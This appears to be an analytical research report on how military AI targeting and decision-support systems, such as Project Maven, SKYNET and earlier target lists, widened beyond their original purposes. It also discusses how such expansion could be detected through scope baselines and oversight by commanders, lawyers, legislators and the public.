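# Mission expansion in wartime AI targeting systems and how it could be detected

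## What counts as mission expansion in an AI targeting system?

Mission expansion means using an AI targeting system for purposes, people, places or decisions beyond those set by its documents or earlier practice. Most of these systems are decision support systems, software that analyses data and recommends or ranks options but leaves the formal decision to a person. Militaries have used simpler versions for decades. With machine learning, a single system can now sift satellite images, intercepted calls and phone locations together and suggest people and things to attack. Two well-known examples are the American Maven Smart System, which grew out of a project for sorting drone video, and Lavender, which Israeli officers have described as marking people in Gaza as suspected militants.

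"Mission expansion" is a neutral term. A commander may have good reason to put a tool to a new use, and that use may be lawful. It becomes a problem when the people responsible for the tool, or for the war, do not know about the new use.

### One target, from sensor to strike

Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher parked beside a warehouse. Algorithms that recognise set classes of object, including launchers, towed guns, radars and ships, search the image and mark a match. In the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, the mark then appears on a live map layer in Maven that the whole staff can see at once, according to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. At this stage, nobody has made a decision about the launcher. An analyst checks the image against other intelligence and, if the match holds up, proposes the launcher for attack in what is called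 a target nomination.

*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine on targeting, sets out the following steps. Staff open an electronic folder on the launcher and record what it does for the enemy, where it is and what legal questions it raises. When the folder meets a set standard, the launcher goes on a list of candidates. The commander may then ask the intelligence agencies to vet it, which means confirming that it is what the staff think it is. Vetting is optional because the agencies could not vet every target. Validation is a firmer check, in which a board or similar body tests the candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on whom and what forces may attack and under what conditions. Hospitals, schools and embassies are on a separate no-strike list.

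Planners then choose a weapon and estimate collateral damage, meaning the likely harm to civilians and their property. A military lawyer advises on the law and the rules of engagement. The commander approves, amends or rejects the prioritised list, and the most sensitive cases go to the secretary of defense or the president. After a unit strikes, analysts assess the damage and may recommend a second attack.

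For planned air strikes, this takes about 72 hours. If the launcher looks ready to drive off, the staff run a shorter sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess). An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete most of that sequence alone, with much less coordination and approval.

Software can be used at nearly every step of the targeting cycle. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, divide the cycle into setting goals, identifying targets, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. They regard meaningful AI support for setting goals as mostly an aspiration, and place current and near-future uses in the other three phases. In a worked example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems*, the software gives analysts a ranked target list with a confidence level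 and damage estimate for each entry. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft already overhead. The software offers a weapon with a larger blast radius and a revised damage estimate for the commander and the lawyer to weigh.

People make every formal decision in that example, but they base it on a list, a set of options and an estimate that software produced. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) are therefore wary of the word "support", because it assumes that the person ends up better placed to judge.

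The software also reduces the number of people in a position to notice a change in the targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with roughly 20 people. The earlier cell, which many regard as the most efficient in American military history, had more than 2,000.

### The forms it takes

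| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Target category | A tool for finding senior commanders starts nominating rank-and-file fighters. |
| Cut-off score | Software that flagged people scoring above 90 now flags everyone above 70. |
| Theatre or enemy | A unit takes a vehicle detector trained on desert images to a war in northern forests. |
| Kind of decision | Analysts who used a tool to sort intelligence begin using it to choose targets. |
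| Source of data | Phone records that a government gathered to run checkpoints feed a list of people to strike. |

Official target categories can be too broad to show a change in what a system targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) divides all targets into five types: facilities, individuals, virtual targets, equipment and organisations. A general and a cook in the same army are both "individuals", so expanding from generals to cooks would not change the target type. Anyone watching for expansion needs narrower categories.

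The cut-off score above which the software flags a person or object is even harder to see from outside. In an invented example, software scores 100,000 men in a city, 1,000 of whom are fighters. At a high cut-off it flags 600 fighters and 60 civilians, so one flagged man in eleven is a civilian. At a lower cut-off it flags 900 fighters and 900 civilians, so one in two is a civilian. Lowering the cut-off exposes a wider range of people to attack, even though the software is the same and still labels every flagged man a "fighter".

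Moving a system to a new theatre matters because machine-learning models tend to fail on data unlike their training data. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape differs. Operators cannot always tell that performance has dropped.

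Maven is an example of a system that moved from intelligence to strike decisions. Its developers first meant it to speed up intelligence analysis, but the military has since used it for targeting, logistics and disaster relief, according to the US Army War College's War Room podcast. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) treats intelligence processing and target nomination as separate uses with separate dangers, even though both are forms of decision support. For example, mislabelling a truck in an intelligence summary misleads the reader, but the same error can get the driver killed if the truck is in a strike queue.

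The reuse of data has been studied the longest, under the name "function creep". *Function creep and privacy*, a Dutch study, defines it to include both adding new functions to an existing system and linking data gathered for one function to a system that serves another. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops stresses that the change is hard to notice and open to dispute. An essay from the AI Now Institute argues that expansion is how algorithmic systems normally work, rather than an exception. If that is right, and Maven's history fits it, finding that a military tool has expanded proves little by itself. One still has to ask whether anyone decided to expand it and, if so, who.

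Two other things can be mistaken for mission expansion. The first is a high volume of strikes. In the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets, and after three weeks the pace settled at 300 to 500 a day, Al-Monitor (2026) reports. The total passed 13,000, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). If all of those targets were missile sites, command posts and other things the tools were meant to find, the high numbers reflect only a bigger war.

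A higher volume of targets can, however, expand a system's mission if it leaves people too little time to check them. Army leaders hope that firing units with Maven will one day make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. In a cell of twenty people, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. At some pace like this, people stop examining individual targets, and the software's recommendation becomes the decision. Probasco and colleagues, relying on press interviews with Israeli personnel, describe a similar shift in Gaza after October 2023.

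Plain error can also look like mission expansion. On the first day in Iran, a strike hit a school in a building that had once been part of a military complex. If the cause was an out-of-date record, the staff meant to attack the kind of target they were supposed to attack but had the facts wrong. As a rough test, a strike was an error if it would have fallen within the tool's purpose had the facts been as the staff believed. The test does not clearly separate error from expansion when a tool has moved to an unfamiliar theatre, because a cluster of errors may then be the first visible sign of the move.

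### Ordered and unordered expansion

An expansion is ordered if someone with authority approved it, publicly or secretly, as when a headquarters amends the rules of engagement to let its software nominate bridges. It is unordered if it grew out of practice in units without that approval, as when night-shift analysts find that a launcher detector also picks out fuel lorries and start nominating those.

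Conditions in the US military favour unordered expansion. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every combatant command held licences by early 2026. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) observes that units are working out "organically" where to apply decision support next, which helps rapid innovation but makes coordination and control harder. The paper also proposes extending Maven to ammunition resupply. If the Army adopted that plan, it would be a fairly innocent case of ordered expansion.

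Ordered and unordered expansions leave different evidence. An ordered expansion leaves records, such as an order, a revised rule or a new setting that someone approved. An automatic check that compares a tool's settings with its approved settings will find nothing wrong, since the order changed both. Only people who can read the orders and compare them with what the military told lawyers, legislators or the public can detect the expansion. An unordered expansion has no order to read, and even the commander may not know about it. The evidence comes from how the tool is used, such as log entries or a gradual change in the kinds of target that a unit nominates. An unordered expansion can also become an ordered one, because a commander who learns of it and lets it continue has arguably approved it.

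### The scope baseline

Identifying mission expansion requires comparing what the tool does now with its earlier purpose. The scope baseline is the written or observable statement of that purpose. Without one, a critic can call a use alarming or unlawful but cannot show that it goes beyond what the tool was for.

Probasco and colleagues make the fullest case for writing the scope down, and their argument is about safety. Testing shows how a model behaves under the conditions tested. With a clear scope, testers know which conditions to cover and operators know which uses the tests don't support. If the scope is vague, operators "are likely to stretch the limits" and give the system tasks it wasn't developed or validated for. Probasco and colleagues worry most about products built on large language models, which vendors have presented as all-purpose assistants that identify enemy units, draft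 plans and pass commands to drones. Their evidence comes mainly from machine learning in general, including shopping and traffic models that broke down when habits changed in 2020, so their prediction about soldiers is an inference, though a reasonable one.

The argument has a gap for anyone interested in detection, because it doesn't separate the uses for which a tool is reliable from the uses somebody has authorised. A general may approve a tool for a job without any testing, and software may also perform very well at unapproved jobs. A useful baseline therefore records both which uses are reliable and which are authorised.

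Real programmes often record neither in much detail. Maven's developers worked in 90-day cycles towards goals, without fixed requirements, and the general who championed the project judged it by how efficient targeting became. Probasco credits this freedom for much of Maven's success. But it also leaves a baseline close to "make targeting better", which almost any later use of the software in targeting would fit.

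If no document states a system's original mission, an observer can use substitutes. One is the list of object classes that an image detector recognises. Adding a class normally requires new training, which gives the change a date. A general-purpose language model has no such list. Another substitute is early practice. If a unit used a tool only against artillery for its first year, later use against houses stands out. But practice is weaker evidence than a document, because the military can reply that it never promised to use the tool only against artillery.

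A technical description of the software is also not enough on its own. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot air-defence missile. In manual mode the operator decides whether to fire, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages by itself. The hardware is identical in both modes, and its role depends on its configuration, the rules of engagement and the command over it, so a baseline has to include all three. Among allies, the baseline also has to state whose definitions apply. The United States, for example, has entered a formal reservation to NATO targeting doctrine because NATO defines "target" more broadly than the United States does.

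Some settings are meant to change. *AI for Military Decision Making*, a 2025 paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advises commanders to fix the time, place and context for using a system and to prepare their forces to adapt its settings as conditions and risk tolerance change. Under that advice, lowering a cut-off score is sometimes part of the plan. It counts as expansion only if it departs from a baseline that sets the permitted range and names who may alter it.

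### Who has to notice, and how to grade the means

A commander needs to know about mission expansion within hours or days, while there is still time to halt a practice, and has the best access to the records. A military lawyer needs to know before approving a strike, and again when a change is large enough to call for a weapons review, the legal check of a new or modified weapon, means or method of warfare before its use. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not extend to decision support systems. It therefore does not prompt lawyers to check those systems for mission expansion. Legislators work over months and see budgets and briefings but not the system's logs, so a log that is useful to a commander may be useless to them. The public usually learns last, from leaks, journalists and records of the dead.

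This report gives each detection mechanism one of three grades for how well experience supports it. A mechanism gets the highest grade if it has caught a real case of mission expansion. It gets the middle grade if a real case left the kind of trace it is meant to detect, but nobody found the case that way. It gets the lowest grade if no known case bears on it and only argument supports it.

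## Did target lists and databases widen in earlier wars?

Target lists widened well before militaries had systems like Maven. NATO widened its list by order in Afghanistan, as did the United States in its drone campaigns over Pakistan and Yemen. The Phoenix programme in Vietnam probably widened too, through practice in the districts. SKYNET, an American programme that used machine learning to score phone users, is a weaker case because nobody has shown that it led to a strike.

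| Case | Original purpose | Later use | How it became known | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Capture or win over Viet Cong officials | Allegedly, counting other dead and detained people as officials | Accusers, Congress, an archived database | Good on totals, weak on quotas |
| Afghanistan target list | Kill or capture insurgent leaders | Lower ranks and drug traffickers | Senate staff report, then leaked documents | Good |
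| Signature strikes | Kill named militants | Kill unnamed people who fitted a pattern | Press reports, later official statements | Good on existence, poor on criteria |
| SKYNET | Find al-Qaeda couriers | None shown | Leaked slides | Good on the experiment, none on strikes |

### Phoenix

The United States and South Vietnam began Phoenix in 1967 to pool intelligence from many separate police, army and militia services on the Viet Cong's political organisation, which the Americans called its "infrastructure". The CIA's *Everything Senators Might Want to Know About Phoenix* (1973), a briefing for the Senate confirmation hearings of William Colby, who had overseen the programme, describes its official scope. The scope included leaders (category A) and working cadre (category B), but not supporters who weren't active members (category C) or villagers whom the Viet Cong had forced to help. A province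 chief could sign an arrest order only after three different agencies had reported on the suspect. Another CIA paper ranked the programme's preferred outcomes, with defection first, capture second and "destruction" last.

The Pentagon's research agency began work on a national database in January 1969. Local staff copied dossiers onto coded worksheets, and the national police transferred these to punch cards and then to an IBM mainframe. Douglass (2015), in *Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence*, analysed the surviving copy, which covers July 1970 to December 1972 and holds 73,712 suspects. Staff had entered 65% of them only after they had died, been captured or defected. The programme had "neutralised" roughly 49,800 of the people in the file, but only about 1,700 of those had first been entered as suspects at large. The database therefore did little to pick targets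 and mostly recorded what had already happened to them.

Local offices may already have suspected a person who was added to the file late, because they kept paper blacklists that nobody typed in. A late entry also doesn't prove that the person was innocent. One man in the file, To Van Xiem, had belonged to the Communist Party since 1951 and worked for a provincial farmers' association. He was on no blacklist when he defected in March 1971, and clerks gave him a new serial number four days later.

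Still, a quota would produce late entries. Viet Cong officials carried government identity papers and used aliases, according to HistoryNet, so finding one took patient work. A district chief with a monthly quota could fill it more easily by listing a dead villager as an official, as Vietnam Veterans Against the War, a campaigning group, alleges happened. He could also accept a denunciation from a neighbour with a grudge, as Citizendium's *Phoenix Program*, an online encyclopedia entry, alleges. Neither is a strong source. Douglass gives firmer but less specific support, stating that national guidelines influenced targeting goals and reporting, and that some people in the file were victims of outside forces whom the programme claimed afterwards.

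The government's justification was that these officials were part of the enemy's war effort. The CIA briefing blames them for more than 6,000 South Vietnamese deaths in 1969 alone, including those of village chiefs whom army battalions could not protect. It denies that Phoenix was an assassination programme and says most of the officials killed died in combat in fortified areas. The database partly supports this, since 31% of those neutralised had died, 45% were captives and 24% were defectors. Colby gave figures of 20,587 killed and 29,978 imprisoned between August 1968 and May 1971, which a lawyers' declaration on the Mary Ferrell Foundation site repeats.

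But this defence covers only how people died, and doesn't answer the charge that Phoenix widened to include people it wasn't meant to target. If Phoenix did expand, probably no one ordered it to, since the written categories excluded the people whom units are said to have counted. Officials had some means of checking at the time, because the database had a field for whether the person listed had been the specific target of an operation. Critics made their accusations during the war, but outside researchers couldn't test them against the database until decades later. RAND's *The Phoenix Program and Contemporary Counterinsurgency* (2009) found that admirers and detractors still disagreed about what Phoenix had been.

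### Afghanistan and the drug traffickers

American commanders in Afghanistan spent years refusing to fight the drug trade. In late 2004 Bobby Charles, who ran narcotics policy at the State Department, asked Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, to make fighting it part of the military mission. The generals resisted and Rumsfeld turned him down. Commanders worried about "mission creep", according to *Afghanistan's Narco War* (2009), a Senate Foreign Relations Committee staff report. Their refusals give a fairly clear baseline for judging whether the mission later widened, although nobody wrote them down as a limit on the target list.

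The Joint Prioritized Effects List was a register of people whom NATO forces could kill, capture or watch. In October 2008 NATO defence ministers decided that drug networks were legitimate targets, and commanders added traffickers to the list for the first time. *Obama's Lists*, published by Der Spiegel in December 2014, attributes this to an NSA document and draws partly on the archive of the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. Officers told Senate staff that by the summer of 2009 the list included 367 people to kill or capture, of whom 50, about one in seven, were "nexus targets" linking drugs and the insurgency.

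NATO commanders disagreed about how much proof they needed to put a drug trafficker on a target list. In early 2009 General Bantz John Craddock, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, ordered that targeted killing be extended to drug producers. He thought nobody needed to prove that a particular producer's money reached the Taliban. Egon Ramms, a German general in NATO, called the order illegal. After a struggle inside the alliance, NATO changed it to require an investigation of each case. Two American generals later told the Senate staff that a trafficker needed proven links to the insurgency, supported by two verifiable human sources and substantial further evidence. They said the authority covered the battlefield and did not allow assassinations elsewhere. Their account fits the amended order better than Craddock's original.

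The justification for the change was the Taliban's drug income, which the NSA document, citing a United Nations estimate, puts at $300 million a year. The document concludes that the insurgents could not be beaten while the drug trade went on. American officers held that the rules of engagement and the law of war, as they interpreted them, already allowed the change. DTN News' *US Targets Afghan Drug Lords* (2009) reported that a Pentagon spokesman publicly called militants with links to the drug trade legitimate targets. When some member states questioned the legality, NATO's secretary general replied that the alliance had put filters in place.

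The list also reached further down the ranks. Der Spiegel found up to 750 names on it at a time, including many middle and lower-level Taliban. On 7 February 2011 a British helicopter crew hunted a "mid-level commander" with priority three on a scale of one to four. Their missile killed a boy and badly wounded his father before they shot the commander. Another entry was a deserter from the Afghan army whom NATO staff considered killing partly to "send a clear message" to others like him. The list grew from 367 names in 2009 to 744 in September 2010, but the number of targets may not have doubled, because the larger figure may include people whom NATO was only watching. Atta Mohammed Noor, a serving provincial governor, was on the list only to be watched.

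The addition of traffickers has the best evidence of the four cases. Serving officers described it to a legislature, which published their account within a year of the NATO decision, and leaked documents later confirmed it. The people who ordered the expansion defended it in public. The evidence on the lower ranks comes only from the leak. NATO's command in Afghanistan declined to answer Der Spiegel's questions about it, saying only that its missions complied with international law.

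### Strikes on people without names

The first known American drone strike in Yemen, in November 2002, killed Abu Ali al-Harithi, an al-Qaeda suspect whom the CIA had been tracking. The first in Pakistan, in June 2004, killed the Taliban commander Nek Muhammad. In both countries, the early practice was to identify a person and then strike. From 2008, the CIA also attacked unidentified people in Pakistan's tribal areas who behaved as militants would, for instance by training at a suspected camp or driving armed towards the Afghan border. Officials called these "signature strikes". The Obama administration continued them and in 2012 approved a version for Yemen that officials described as narrower.

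Newspapers disclosed the change for Pakistan in 2010 and for Yemen in 2012, citing unnamed current and former officials. Official confirmation came later, in stages. In April 2015 the White House announced that strikes that January had killed two American members of al-Qaeda, neither of whom was specifically targeted, and two hostages whose presence was unknown to the CIA. A policy that President Obama signed in 2013 and the government released in 2016 includes rules for attacking people whose identity officials do not know. The existence of signature strikes is therefore well established. But neither the behaviours that qualified nor a list of signature strikes is public, so it is impossible to say whether the qualifying patterns loosened over time.

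Defenders of these strikes argue that soldiers in any war shoot at enemies whose names they don't know. Michael Hayden, who directed the CIA when the strikes began, wrote in 2016 that they rested on several strands of intelligence and long surveillance of the site. The comparison with soldiers is legally difficult because an infantryman usually sees a uniform or a rifle pointed at him, while a drone crew may see only men loading a truck. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* cites a treaty rule that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The Pentagon's law of war manual rejected that presumption at the time, but a 2023 revision adopted one. Just Security also warns that relying on phone data could replace the legal test of what a person did with a test of whom he associates with.

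It is hard to check after a strike who the dead were. American records classed the great majority of people killed in drone strikes as "unknown", according to the same article. DW reported from a leaked Pentagon study that air strikes in Operation Haymaker, an Afghan campaign of 2012 and early 2013, killed 155 people, of whom 19 were the intended targets. The campaign targeted named people, so its figures are not direct evidence about signature strikes, but they do show that a target list may reveal little about who dies.

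### SKYNET

In 2011 the CIA found Osama bin Laden by tracking a courier who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. A year later, analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, tested whether phone records could identify other couriers. *SKYNET*, an NSA slide presentation from June 2012, describes the experiment. The analysts took about 55 million phone identities seen in Pakistan and measured 80 features of how each one travelled and communicated. They had seven pairs of phone and SIM numbers belonging to known couriers as examples of the target.

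They left out one pair at a time, trained a model on the rest and checked how high that pair scored. Their best method was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests of a phone's behaviour. The false alarm rates in the table below assume a cut-off score at which the model misses half the couriers. The last column shows each rate multiplied by 55 million.

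| Method | False alarm rate | Phones wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 50% | 27.5 million |
| Similarity to the average known courier | 20% | 11 million |
| Random forest, known couriers only | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest, with extra examples | 0.008% | 4,400 |

Even the lowest rate is far too high to identify individuals. If Pakistan had a hypothetical 100 couriers, the best model would flag 50 of them along with 4,400 other people, so about one flagged phone in 90 would belong to a courier. The rates are also uncertain because the analysts had so few confirmed couriers to test against.

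To get more training data, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers that had "interesting" travel patterns. These extra examples loosened the category of "courier" to include people who met those two criteria, and no commander had to approve the change. The false alarm rate fell by a factor of more than 20, but the presentation's measure of how highly the known couriers ranked got slightly worse, from about 1/10 to 1/14.

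The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) made public the slide that names him, which labels him a member of al-Qaeda and records his employer. Zaidan "absolutely" denied membership, according to The Intercept's *U.S. Government Designated Prominent Al Jazeera Journalist* (2015). He had interviewed bin Laden and received taped messages from him, so it isn't surprising that his phone moved like a courier's. He already had a number on a terrorism watch list, which suggests that the accusation was older than the score. The NSA would not explain the accusation or the score, and it has not publicly justified the program.

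No strike has been shown to result from a SKYNET score. The Benton Institute's *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* repeats the claim in its title from a 2016 Ars Technica article, but the leaked slides describe preliminary results. A second set of SKYNET slides, from The Intercept, lists the courier models among many other items, such as frequent SIM swapping. The journalist Martin Robbins questioned whether anyone had used the output for targeting, and Just Security considered it more likely that such analysis was one source among several. Hayden's 2014 remark that "we kill people based on metadata" confirms that phone data contributed to strikes, but not that this model did.

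The courts have not settled the matter. Zaidan sued over his alleged place on an American kill list, but a federal judge dismissed his claim in 2018, noting that he had not identified anyone on SKYNET's list whom the United States had attacked. *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing* (Klehm, 2021) reports that an appeals court later dismissed the case of his fellow plaintiff, Bilal Abdul Kareem, who had survived five bombings in Syria. Both rulings depended on whether the men could show enough to sue, which is hard to do when the list is secret.

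The only widening documented for SKYNET is in its source of data. Pakistani telephone companies had collected call records to run their networks, and the NSA used those records to score millions of people on how closely they resembled a terrorist's messenger.

### Causes that need no software, and what scoring changes

In all three wars, forces ran short of targets they could name and verify. Phoenix had trouble identifying secret officials. In Afghanistan, the Taliban replaced its dead, and a 2009 CIA study cited by Der Spiegel rated its ability to replace them as high. A force short of targets can target lower ranks, add the enemy's financiers or stop requiring names, and NATO and the CIA between them did all three. Shortage was probably not the only motive. Drug money paid for roadside bombs, so a commander could want traffickers on the list even if many Taliban leaders remained.

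Measuring progress by the number of targets makes a shortage of targets worse. Of these wars, only Vietnam has prompted allegations of formal quotas, but the coalition in Afghanistan also kept a running total. In August 2010 General David Petraeus told diplomats in Kabul that his forces had neutralised at least 365 insurgent commanders in three months. That is about four a day, so either the Taliban had many commanders or the coalition was using the term loosely. Israeli officers have since described pressure for daily targets in Gaza.

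Loose categories allowed more people to be counted as enemies without anyone breaking a rule. The Phoenix database had a job code for personnel of a women's association that counted as part of the Viet Cong's infrastructure. When NATO planners estimated civilian casualties in Afghanistan, they treated a target's bodyguards, drivers and male attendants as combatants, whether or not they were. Germany, by contrast, accepted a nomination to the target list only if the person had ordered, prepared or taken part in attacks, and it sent each file through a headquarters near Berlin and then the defence ministry. In September 2010, only 11 of the 744 names on the list came from the German-run north. The north was also quieter than the south, so the German rule does not fully explain the low number.

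Machine scoring removes one of these limits, because a model that ranks 55 million phones never runs out of candidates. Verification, however, stays as slow as before. Only 21 of SKYNET's top 500 phones were already under surveillance. The analysts took that as a sign that they were "on the right track", but it left 479 phones to investigate, and a unit under pressure for targets might not wait for those checks.

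Scoring also makes it harder to object when a target list widens. Adding traffickers to the list in Afghanistan required a ministers' meeting and a written order, and Ramms could call the order illegal because it named a new kind of person. An order to lower a cut-off score doesn't say who will be added, so an officer would first have to find out who falls between the old score and the new one before raising the same objection.

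## How did Project Maven move from sorting drone video to finding targets?

Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, founded Project Maven on 26 April 2017 with a short memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017). He gave the team the narrow first task of automating part of the work of watching drone video for the campaign against Islamic State (ISIS), with software that would detect objects, classify them and alert an analyst. By 2026 the Maven Smart System was helping to find targets and plan strikes, and it was in all the US combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations in each region or field.

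Senior officials appear to have wanted most of this expansion, but they did not announce it, and some of it became public only years later.

### What the memo allowed

The memo's plans for Maven went beyond drone video. Once the first 90-day rounds of work had succeeded, the team was to give priority to putting similar technology into "other defense intelligence mission areas" and to bring together existing AI projects from across the Pentagon's intelligence organisations. Work put the under secretary of defense for intelligence in charge, set up a steering group that included the general counsel's office, and asked to be updated monthly. The inspector general and the official who deals with Congress were on the memo's distribution list.

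An extension from drone video to satellite photographs or captured documents would therefore have followed the plan. It is less clear whether the plan covered target nomination. The memo does not mention targets or strikes, and every extension Work foresaw was to intelligence. But he also wanted "actionable intelligence" and better military decisions, and intelligence staff help to develop targets. A lawyer could argue either way, but the narrower reading, which excludes target nomination, is more natural because operations staff choose what to attack.

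Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a history of Maven in 2026, told The Wire China that some of the founders had always intended it for targeting, although for several years nobody used the word even in internal discussions. *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from her book, attributes the same intention to Colonel Drew Cukor, the marine who ran the project day to day, and to his backers. Work told her that he saw AI as a step towards autonomy, including a digital system that would find targets and act as mission control. The team avoided mentioning targeting because AI targeting was controversial and almost untested, it crossed the bureaucratic line between intelligence and operations, and they did not want Maven to fail before it had started.

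Some of Project Maven's early work also went beyond what the Pentagon disclosed. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the team was analysing and translating captured enemy texts and had been trying from the beginning to put AI on drones and perhaps missiles.

Founders who have watched Maven succeed at targeting may remember their early plans for it as clearer than they were. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, also raises the possibility that officials sometimes gave Manson a curated view. According to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Cukor first wanted Google to build a "Google Earth for war", a map on which a user could click a white dot and take its coordinates for an attack. This detail is harder to attribute to hindsight. Google decided in 2018 not to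 renew its contract after staff protests, so the idea must date from Maven's first year or so.

Outsiders have few ways to check this history. The Pentagon has exempted Maven from freedom-of-information requests since soon after the Google protests, and the program's budget is classified. The founding memo is public, but most of the later history rests on testimony that Manson gathered.

### Somalia and Barisha

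Work wanted software in the field by the end of 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), citing Manson's reporting, recounts that the team installed its algorithms at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia, that December and introduced them to the wars in Iraq and Syria the same month. The main enemy in Somalia was al-Shabaab, so within eight months Maven had gone beyond the campaign Work named in its first task.

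The team chose Somalia partly because a team member knew a commander there and partly because a failure would upset fewer people. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars. Cukor told his staff not to break the law but minded less if they broke policy. He also pushed to use barely tested software in live wars, arguing that it would not improve otherwise.

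At first the algorithm was nearly useless. It examined each video frame separately and could recognise a truck in one frame and miss it in the next, so its labels flickered. It also marked far too many things, and the special operations troops disconnected it. Maven then sent someone who understood drone analysis to work beside them and adjust the display. They had to decide, for instance, whether to mark a person with an outline box or a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Opinions began to change after a live raid in which an algorithm picked out someone hiding in bushes whom no human viewer had seen. Even so, Kraus reports, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

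In 2018 Maven reached more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan. Its algorithms now also analysed text, photographs, security-camera feeds and footage from tethered balloons, which fits the memo's plan for other intelligence work. Early users had viewed Maven's detections in their existing drone-video programs, but that year Cukor asked Palantir, a data-analysis company, and several competitors to build a single screen combining every feed. Palantir's version became the Maven Smart System. This change was less conspicuous than the expansion but probably mattered more. Cukor wanted to deliver AI straight to operations staff, bypassing the intelligence organisations that the memo had set Maven up to serve.

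An early attack linked to Maven took place in the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of ISIS, and most of their surveillance was on it. About 300 metres away, a farm worker named Barakat was on his way home from an olive press with two friends. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed both friends and took off Barakat's right arm.

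The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results. The public learned of Maven's role only from Manson's book, seven years after the attack.

The Barisha raid is hard to classify as either sorting video or finding targets. The software found a vehicle in surveillance footage during the campaign against ISIS and raised an alert, which is close to what Work had ordered in 2017. The detection could show only that a vehicle was there. The alert led to a strike without any change to the algorithm, because it reached a commander in the middle of a raid instead of an analyst with time to ask who was in the vehicle.

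### Targeting trials and "points of interest"

The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps explicitly took up targeting in 2020 and ran its first experiment with the Maven Smart System that August. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, one of the corps' officers, said the experiment showed "the art of the possible". Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the test did not go especially well, but by 2022 the platform was central to how the corps handled targets. Meanwhile, Maven's developers had started training models on satellite photographs, since an enemy can shoot down or jam a drone more easily than a satellite.

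When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, soldiers from the corps joined US European Command in a cell that looked for Russian forces and passed their locations to the Ukrainians. A typical package gave an elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise position. By May the corps was sending these packages frequently. It sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day. The Ukrainians sometimes responded within seconds of an American detection.

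The Americans called these packages "points of interest" because Washington did not want to imply that it was fighting Russia directly. Manson told Bateman that the packages stopped just short of the legal definition of a target. The distinction had some basis, since the Ukrainians decided whether to fire. But the time and position of an enemy vehicle are the core of a target nomination, and the Ukrainians had guided rockets. An inspector who searched the corps's records for "targets" might have found none on the day it sent 267 points of interest, and wrongly concluded that Maven was still an intelligence tool.

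People were also playing a smaller part in each decision. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm's findings as "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, who commanded the corps at the time, later agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system and predicted that all of this would eventually be automated.

### Why the software failed in new places

An object detector learns from images in which people have drawn boxes around objects and named them. Training adjusts the model until its boxes and names match theirs. The model learns which patterns of pixels go with the label "tank" in those images, not what a tank is as a soldier understands it. These patterns may include a sharp shadow on pale sand, and some of them disappear in a forest or under snow.

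Much of Maven's early training video came from the Middle East. When the team tried the software in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different, accuracy fell to 30% or lower. In Ukraine, detection scores dropped to between 10% and 30%. The algorithms failed to recognise tanks and could not recognise objects in snow. They also couldn't tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were no use for assessing damage after a strike.

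To fix this, the team retrained the algorithms on local images. It gathered more satellite pictures, including some of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and pressed Microsoft, Amazon and other suppliers for better algorithms, sometimes overnight. Scores recovered slowly. Snow was evidently still a problem in 2024, when Maven reportedly identified tanks correctly about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow, according to figures cited by the Brennan Center.

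Retraining also requires people to label the images. Maven's first labellers were volunteers from the armed services, who labelled inconsistently and sometimes scrawled expletives on the pictures. The team then tried a series of companies, with mixed results. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now oversees part of Maven, has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

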